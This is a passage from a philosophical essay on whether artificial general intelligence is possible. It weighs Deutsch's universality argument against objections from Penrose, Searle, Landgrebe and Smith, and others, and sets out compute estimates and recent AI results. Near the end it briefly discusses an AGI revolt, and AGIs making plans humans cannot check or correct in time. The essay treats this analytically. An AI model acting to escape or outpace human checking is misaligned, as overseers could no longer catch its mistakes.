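$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G},$$

where $E_G$ is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements. In most matter, random disturbances from the surroundings would hide the effect. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose suggests that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, hold superpositions long enough for some non-computable law to select the outcome.

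Aaronson replies that, by physicists' calculations, the brain's hot, wet environment destroys superpositions far too quickly, and that microtubules are common in other cells too. Penrose cites preliminary experiments that appear to show quantum effects in microtubules at body temperature. But even a brain full of quantum effects would be computable, if slowly, unless the collapse also followed a non-computable law, and there is no experimental evidence for such a law. Penrose's argument may also be too broad. He notes that it also applies to a machine with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no Turing machine can. If the argument worked, it would seem to rule out almost any precisely specified mechanism for mathematical insight, including one that used new physics.

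### A weaker premise is enough

The argument for AGI does not need a perfect simulation. At body temperature, molecules constantly jostle the parts of a brain, and the channels that let ions into neurons open and close partly at random. Aaronson considers it plausible that the brain amplifies such tiny fluctuations enough to affect a decision within perhaps thirty seconds. If so, even an excellent simulation of a particular person would soon make different choices from the original. But an exact physical copy of that person would also diverge, and it would be no less intelligent than the original.

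Premise 1 can therefore be weakened to the claim that a computer can simulate a brain with errors smaller than the brain's own thermal noise. The errors must not all push in the same direction, or they could add up to a change that noise would not cause. A simulation this accurate would differ from the brain about as much as the brain's own activity would vary if the same minute happened twice. Penrose accepts a version of this point. He thinks chaos is a problem for a simulation that must predict what will actually happen, as in weather forecasting, but perhaps not for one that only has to produce a plausible outcome.

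The weaker premise avoids most of the trouble with Deutsch's proof. If a probability in the brain is a non-computable number, the simulation can round it, because thermal noise has a much larger effect than the later digits. The simulation doesn't need a quantum computer either, because a classical computer can approximate the same physics, however slowly. A quantum computer would matter in practice only if thinking relied on quantum effects that are slow to simulate classically. In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch says that he and most researchers in quantum computation find this implausible. Unlike the perfect version, the weaker premise assumes that intelligence can survive small disturbances, but living brains constantly undergo such disturbances and keep working.

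### Is a brain one finite system?

Deutsch counts any physical object that someone could experiment on as finitely realizable. Neuroscientists experiment on brains, so a brain seems to qualify. But a brain does not work alone. It needs a constant supply of blood, and it exchanges signals with a body that moves through a world with other people in it.

Deutsch's proof allows for surroundings, but it treats them roughly as a heat bath, a source of random disturbance, which speech is not. His definition of simulation also involves preparing a machine, leaving it to run and then measuring it, whereas in a conversation each answer affects the next question.

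*On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms* argues against Penrose that Turing's theorem is about programs that run without interruption, while intelligent beings are more like interactive programs, which keep receiving new input. Penrose answers that an interactive program can be converted into one that runs by itself. According to the paper, the converted program inevitably loses some of the interactive program's powers.

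A simulated brain could interact with the world through a real camera, microphone and robot body, or just a keyboard and screen. The program would then have to simulate only the brain and whatever parts of the body keep it working, not its surroundings.

Alternatively, the program could simulate the surroundings too. Nothing travels faster than light, so anything that can affect a brain within the next hour is less than one light-hour away. That region is finite, though it includes the Earth, the Sun and several other planets. The program would not need to simulate all of it, because it does not have to reproduce what really happens in that hour. People remain intelligent in unfamiliar rooms, so a roughly simulated house with a few other people in it might be enough. A simulated child who grew up there might develop badly, but a simulation that began with an adult brain would already contain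 the effects of a normal childhood.

Either repair seems to work. Premise 2 should refer to a brain together with enough of its body and surroundings to keep it thinking, which is still a finite physical system.

### Is simulated intelligence real intelligence?

The best-known objection to premise 3 comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property by which thoughts are about things. He says human intentionality comes from the brain's causal powers, which a program does not reproduce. He applies this to any Turing-machine simulation of the mind, so on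 his view even a neuron-by-neuron simulation would not be enough by itself for intentionality.

A reader of the blog Conscious Entities gives a more everyday version of this objection, that scientists simulate the water cycle without their computers getting wet. This is true, but some simulations do have the property they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and one that simulates a chess player can beat you at chess. The objection therefore depends on whether intelligence is more like wetness or more like addition.

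If intelligence means the ability to solve problems, write proofs and learn new subjects, then a simulation of intelligence is intelligent, just as a simulation of addition really adds. A correct proof is correct whatever produced it. Deutsch's definition of perfect simulation fits this sense of intelligence because it compares only inputs and outputs. A program that gives the same answers as an engineer, with the same probabilities, can do everything the engineer can do by giving answers.

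The argument does not extend as easily to consciousness, because the principle does not exclude two systems that match in every output while only one of them feels anything. Deutsch seems to want the argument to cover consciousness too. According to Conscious Entities, his full essay credits Turing with the conclusion that a program could have all the distinctive attributes of the human brain, including feelings and consciousness. In the abridged version, Deutsch responds to Searle's complaint that the computer is only the latest in a series of metaphors for the mind, after steam engines and telegraphs. He says that universality is not a metaphor because it follows from the known laws of physics. This is a fair reply to someone who doubts that a computer could simulate a brain, but universality does not settle Searle's objection, which is that the simulation might not understand anything.

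Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) raises the further worry that intelligence, like many ordinary things, may have no satisfactory physical description. Almost anything can be a vehicle, for example, so no list of arrangements of atoms defines the class. But a simulation of a busy street would contain vehicles even if the programmer had no definition of one, and simulating a brain would not require a definition of intelligence. The worry is more serious for someone writing an intelligent program from scratch, who has to specify what it should do.

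### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion without Deutsch's principle. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that if they do, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that such AI will exist within centuries unless something like a nuclear war or a decision to stop prevents it.

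By "emulation" Chalmers means a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The claim that this is possible is much easier to defend than the claim that a simulation could produce identical statistics for every possible measurement. Chalmers supports his second premise by claiming that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, which is the approximate version of Deutsch's principle. But he also appeals to the steady growth of biological knowledge, and his premise needs to hold only for brains.

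Chalmers sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, entirely by behaviour, since machines that produced apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He argues separately that a system which duplicated the brain's internal computational structure would be conscious too. Deutsch's principle would not guarantee such a duplicate, because a machine can match the brain's outputs without matching its structure. Chalmers answers Penrose by arguing that an AI need not be a computer program. If brains use some non-algorithmic quantum process, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same process. Such a device would still be a generally intelligent machine, but Deutsch's conclusion that a program can be an AGI would fail.

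### Landgrebe and Smith

The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith replied directly to the argument from the principle in October 2026. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* they call AGI mathematically impossible, although they are strict materialists and don't think that minds involve anything non-physical. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a changing environment. They make three objections to the argument from the principle:

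- The principle is a conjecture about physics. They add that modern physics does not support it, because its models are very incomplete and fit mostly artificial or idealized settings.
- The argument assumes that the programmer has the equations of motion and the starting state. For a brain, this means the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, together with an environment that constantly exchanges energy and information with them. No one has such a model or could measure the starting state.
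- Even an exact simulation of one brain would produce a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a predictive model of an open environment.

A process is non-ergodic if the average over one long history differs from the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player who keeps playing gets one good round for each bad one and loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. The average across players is therefore a bad guide to one player's future. Landgrebe and Smith believe human life is non-ergodic in this way, so even plentiful data about the past cannot guarantee correct predictions about new situations.

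The objection about conjecture applies to premise 1, and Deutsch concedes it in his 1985 paper. It is less damaging to the weaker premise, which is only about brains. The other two objections don't challenge any of the premises, because they concern whether people could ever obtain the program, and the argument's conclusion is only that the program exists. Landgrebe and Smith nearly agree, since they say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known.

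As objections to building an AGI, these two points also assume stricter requirements than necessary. Copying a particular person's future choices might require the exact state of $10^{26}$ particles, but a generally intelligent program needs only some state in which a brain works, and billions of different brains work. As for the single trajectory, every human also lives only one life and has no predictive model of an open environment. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to such an environment without preparation, so a simulation with the same ability would be intelligent by their definition, whether or not it could forecast anything.

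Evolution is another counterexample. It produced brains by variation and selection, without equations for a brain or measurements of its particles, so a process can produce general intelligence without first modelling it. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objects to Deutsch's doubt that evolutionary algorithms could find an AGI, arguing that evolution has already produced general intelligence once, without anyone setting it as the goal.

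Landgrebe and Smith answer that simulability in principle is compatible with their thesis, which is that people cannot obtain the models in practice. This position is coherent, and the principle doesn't refute it. But they also have to show that no other route leads to the program, including routes that, like evolution, need no model of the brain. They try to show this by arguing that training data can't prepare a machine for a non-ergodic world. That argument seems to apply equally to brains, which evolution and childhood also shaped using only information from the past. Evolution did not write software, though, so its success doesn't prove that engineers will find the program.

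### What the existence of brains already shows

Conscious Entities remarks that Deutsch could have argued much more simply that if the brain does it, a machine should be able to do it too. People have general intelligence and are physical objects, so the laws of physics permit physical objects with general intelligence. This argument doesn't depend on any theorem about quantum computers or any view about simulation. Landgrebe and Smith accept both premises, and so does Penrose, who thinks consciousness obeys the same physical laws as everything else.

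But the simple argument doesn't show what else such an object could be made of. General intelligence might depend on the chemistry of neurons, as digestion depends on enzymes, in which case engineers could produce it only by growing something very like a brain. The principle, even in its approximate form, adds that a general-purpose computer with the right software could do the same intellectual work.

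This would make an AGI different from a person in ways we could not have inferred from the existence of brains. In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch points out that anyone could copy an AGI program onto many computers at the touch of a button. He asks whether copies that are still executing identical steps would be one person or many, and how many votes they should get.

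## What the principle does not settle

Deutsch's principle puts no limit on the time or memory that a simulation may use, so a program could satisfy it and still be useless in practice. Deutsch accepts this, and in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* he mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. A short program that compares every route would eventually solve any case, but many cases would take longer than the age of the universe.

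### The cost of a simulation

Take 300 two-state particles. Q needs one qubit for each of them, so 300 qubits. A classical computer that simulates them directly has to store one amplitude for every string of 300 zeros and ones, and there are

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

such strings. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so each atom would have to hold about 20 billion amplitudes. Programmers can often avoid this cost when the particles are only weakly correlated, but they know of no shortcut that works for every quantum system.

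For a brain, the black-hole bound that Deutsch used to argue that physical systems are finite gives an upper limit. A sphere with a radius of 7 cm has about the volume of a human brain and a surface area $A$ of about 0.062 square metres. The bound allows it as many distinguishable states as

$$\frac{Ac^3}{4\hbar G \ln 2} \approx 8.5 \times 10^{67}$$

qubits have. Only a black hole reaches this limit, and a black hole of that size would have about eight times the mass of the Earth. Bekenstein also derived a bound that takes a system's energy into account. For a brain of 1.4 kg it gives about $2.5 \times 10^{42}$ qubits, which is still far beyond any computer that anyone knows how to build.

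Thinking probably needs much less. Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates the computing power needed to do what the brain does without copying its physics. One of his methods starts from the brain's $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal. This gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough, given the right software.

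The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends mostly on how much detail the simulation has to include. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a model of neurons exchanging signals would need about $10^{18}$ operations per second, while a model of the random behaviour of single molecules would need about $10^{43}$. Updating $8.5 \times 10^{67}$ qubits once a second would take about $10^{53}$ times as many operations as Carlsmith's figure.

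The principle is compatible with all of these numbers, so it is a poor guide to when AGI might be built. If intelligence depended on the finest physical detail, nobody would ever run the program. If Carlsmith is right, the hardware already exists. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the low precision that AI programs use. But Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which the principle doesn't help anyone write.

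### Finding the program

There are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible programs one megabyte long, a number with about 2.4 million digits, so nobody could find an AGI by trying them all. Deutsch made a similar point in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, where he told the psychologist Steven Pinker that a universal computer can run a program for speaking any language but doesn't come with one. Once computers are large enough, he said, the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program.

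Deutsch thinks the missing knowledge is philosophical. In "Creative Blocks" he called for a theory of how brains create explanations, which would let us tell, without running a program, whether it can do the same. He compared hoping to build an AGI without such a theory to hoping that skyscrapers will fly if we build them tall enough.

*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) gives his reasons in more detail. Suppose one of our distant ancestors watches somebody cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling. To copy a complex new behaviour like this, the watcher has to guess what each action is for. Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can choose among guesses the watcher already has, but Deutsch argues that it can't produce a new one. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all new knowledge comes from creative guesses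 and creative criticism of them.

He contrasts this with a chess engine. Since Turing's first design in 1948, he writes, programmers have improved chess engines by restricting their search to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a different game. Deutsch concludes that no fixed test can define the right output for an AGI, and that its developers will have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Nearly all of today's AI systems depend on this technique.

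He gave Pinker an example. In 1900, nobody looking for a way to produce unlimited electricity would have suggested studying the uranium atom. A machine built then to solve the problem, but unable to think about uranium, could not have invented nuclear power. The example works well against a machine with a fixed list of permitted ideas, but it is less clear that it works against a language model, which has no such list and learns from an enormous range of human writing.

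The best counterargument comes from evolution. The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights* argues that strong enough reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, will select for creativity and agency because they are useful for many kinds of problem, just as they were for our ancestors. Deutsch instead thinks human creativity evolved because it helped people preserve their culture by copying one another, and that they used it for almost nothing else for hundreds of thousands of years. But this seems to strengthen the counterargument, because if selection for good imitation once produced minds capable of science, training a machine to imitate human writing might too. Deutsch could answer that a machine can imitate text by some shallower method, as he thinks apes imitate one another, but he also says such methods work only for fairly simple behaviour.

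### What AI systems have done so far

In his dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch saw no sign of AGI and denied that ChatGPT was creative. Pinker replied that a poem about electrons Deutsch had posted on his own website seemed pretty creative. Deutsch answered that novelty is not enough for creativity, since even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

In September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch whether a future model, "GPT-8", would count as AGI if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch answered "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Windows Central's report objects that this might show mastery of only one subject.

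Deutsch considers the story behind a discovery as important as the discovery itself. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". In his view, human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, whereas turning a prompt into an output is mechanical. He returned to the subject on 30 July 2026 in a discussion he led on the limitations of language models for the Oxford programme *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*.

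AI has not produced a theory of quantum gravity, but it has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

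AI can also do a growing share of ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

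None of this follows from the principle, which would be just as true if nobody had ever written a program better than a pocket calculator. These results are evidence about which programs people can find. They show that one trained system can do many kinds of work without a theory of how minds create explanations, and that this range has grown quickly. But Fable fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects, so it does not yet have the full range of human abilities.

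Someone on Deutsch's side can reply that people chose all of these problems. A client wrote each freelance brief, and mathematicians had decided long ago what would count as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The sociologist Harry Collins makes a related argument in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026). He accepts that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, such as a game with fixed rules or a set of clean data, including discoveries that people could not make. But he argues that science also requires deciding what counts as data. His example is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but from data that already fitted them. On his view, only members of a scientific community can invent the new language that unforeseen problems require.

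The source of the idea for the Navier–Stokes proof is also disputed. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did less of the creative guessing than it appears.

The point about who chose the problems is good, but "closed" is a strange description of research mathematics. The rules for checking a proof are fixed, but nobody can list in advance the ideas a proof might need, which is how Deutsch described the search for new sources of electricity. I wouldn't infer from a system's proof that it could have invented general relativity, but the proof does make it much harder to believe that training towards a testable goal can only narrow what a program can think of.

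The demand for self-chosen motivations is harder to assess. A language model asked to pick a research problem and explain its choice will give a plausible answer. Deutsch can't accept that answer alone as evidence, because in 2019 he rejected the idea that a program comes closer to being a person the longer it keeps a judge unsure. Altman's test is more convincing because it also requires a major discovery. The demand also means that Deutsch could still deny that a machine was an AGI even if it could do nearly all paid intellectual work.

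### Could an AGI understand things that people cannot?

Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that a human mind can in principle create and understand any explanation. An AGI would be a universal explainer too, so it could surpass people only in speed and memory. He expects technology to give people more of both.

As part of his argument, Deutsch told Patel that the brain's hardware can run any computable program if it has enough time and memory. Some people think that an alien or an AGI might have special hardware for concepts we lack. Deutsch replies that such hardware could only be another computer, and that an artificial device could do the same job for a human by working out which signals to send to the brain. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* concludes that human brains can think anything that AGIs can, because any universal computer can emulate any other.

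Universality alone doesn't imply that people can understand anything that can be understood. Deutsch points out that his washing machine contains a universal computer. With enough extra memory and time, its chip could run the program of any physicist's mind, but the washing machine doesn't understand physics. He also told Patel that one could probably give an ape a human intellect by rewiring its neurons. If so, apes' hardware is nearly good enough already, and they lack the right program. Perhaps people lack some further program in the same way. The astronomer Martin Rees similarly believes that aliens might grasp a theory as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes.

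Deutsch therefore needs a separate claim, that there is no higher kind of understanding than the human kind, which he defends in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). If the supposed barrier is only a lack of speed or memory, he argues, computers can help us across it, just as pencil and paper do. If it is anything else, then saying that we could never understand some part of the world amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which he regards as no better than believing in the supernatural. But something humans can't understand might still have a good, non-supernatural explanation that some other mind understands, just as humans can follow proofs that dogs can't.

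Finite memory is an obvious difficulty. A universal Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but a brain doesn't, and nobody can wipe a brain and load a different program into it. AGIs would be finite too, but their limits could be much higher. A notebook helps only up to a point, because understanding an explanation seems to require holding many of its parts in mind together. Devices that merged smoothly with a brain might remove this limit. But a person who understood a theory that way would be partly a new machine, so this wouldn't show that people as they are now could understand it.

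A person can also run a program without understanding it. Someone who carried out one operation per second by hand would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of an H100's work, and might still not know what the calculation was about. Searle's man in the Chinese room is in the same position. The usual answer to Searle is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Many defenders of AGI give this answer, but anyone who does can't also argue that a person would understand an AGI's thoughts by working through its program. The person would have to learn the ideas, and universality of computation doesn't guarantee that everyone can learn every idea.

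Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's licence, and asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, apart from people with brain damage. He thinks that most of them differ from physicists in what they have learned and what they want to learn, much as an English speaker who can't speak Mandarin differs from one who can. Patel replied that identical twins raised by different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unknown trait might affect how both sets of parents treat the twins. This is possible, but differences in the brain seem at least as good an explanation. Those differences might be only in speed and memory, which Deutsch's theory allows, but they could still determine whether somebody understands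 quantum computing within a human lifetime.

The same consideration applies to AGI. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours. In that time, ten thousand agents can do about a hundred years of continuous work. Deutsch argues that better technology will speed up human thought as well, but engineers can move a program to a faster chip much more easily than they can speed up a neuron. Patel doubted that people could extend their brains as easily as Deutsch suggests. If the upgrades for people arrive even a few years after the AGIs, being able to catch up eventually may not help people much.

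Deutsch and Pinker agree on a different limit, the need for experiments. An AI would have to do them to improve its hardware, and Pinker adds that clinical trials take time however fast the researcher thinks. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could learn everything overnight, but it applies less to mathematics and software, where a computer can do most of the testing.

These disagreements lead to very different expectations of AGI. If people are universal explainers and can keep up with AGIs in speed, AGIs would be more like new citizens than like a superior species. Deutsch thinks they could be dangerous in the way people are, and that the most plausible disaster would be a slave revolt. He would therefore give them full rights and bring them up as members of an open society. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes how its writer regarded AI as humanity's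 greatest threat for about a decade, until Deutsch's work on universality and creativity changed their mind.

If humans cannot understand some explanations, an AGI could make plans that people could not check even with unlimited time. Giving it rights and a good upbringing might still help, but nobody could rely on human criticism to catch its mistakes. Even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand everything, an AGI that thought much faster than they do would create much the same problem for urgent decisions.

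Whether to expect a revolt also depends on what an AGI would want. Pinker asked why a powerful computer should care about being a slave, since its goals are separate from its intelligence. Deutsch answered that a creative system has to choose between conflicting goals and must be able to change its values, or it will eventually get stuck. His answer gives a reason to expect that an AGI's values could change, but not that it would come to want freedom.
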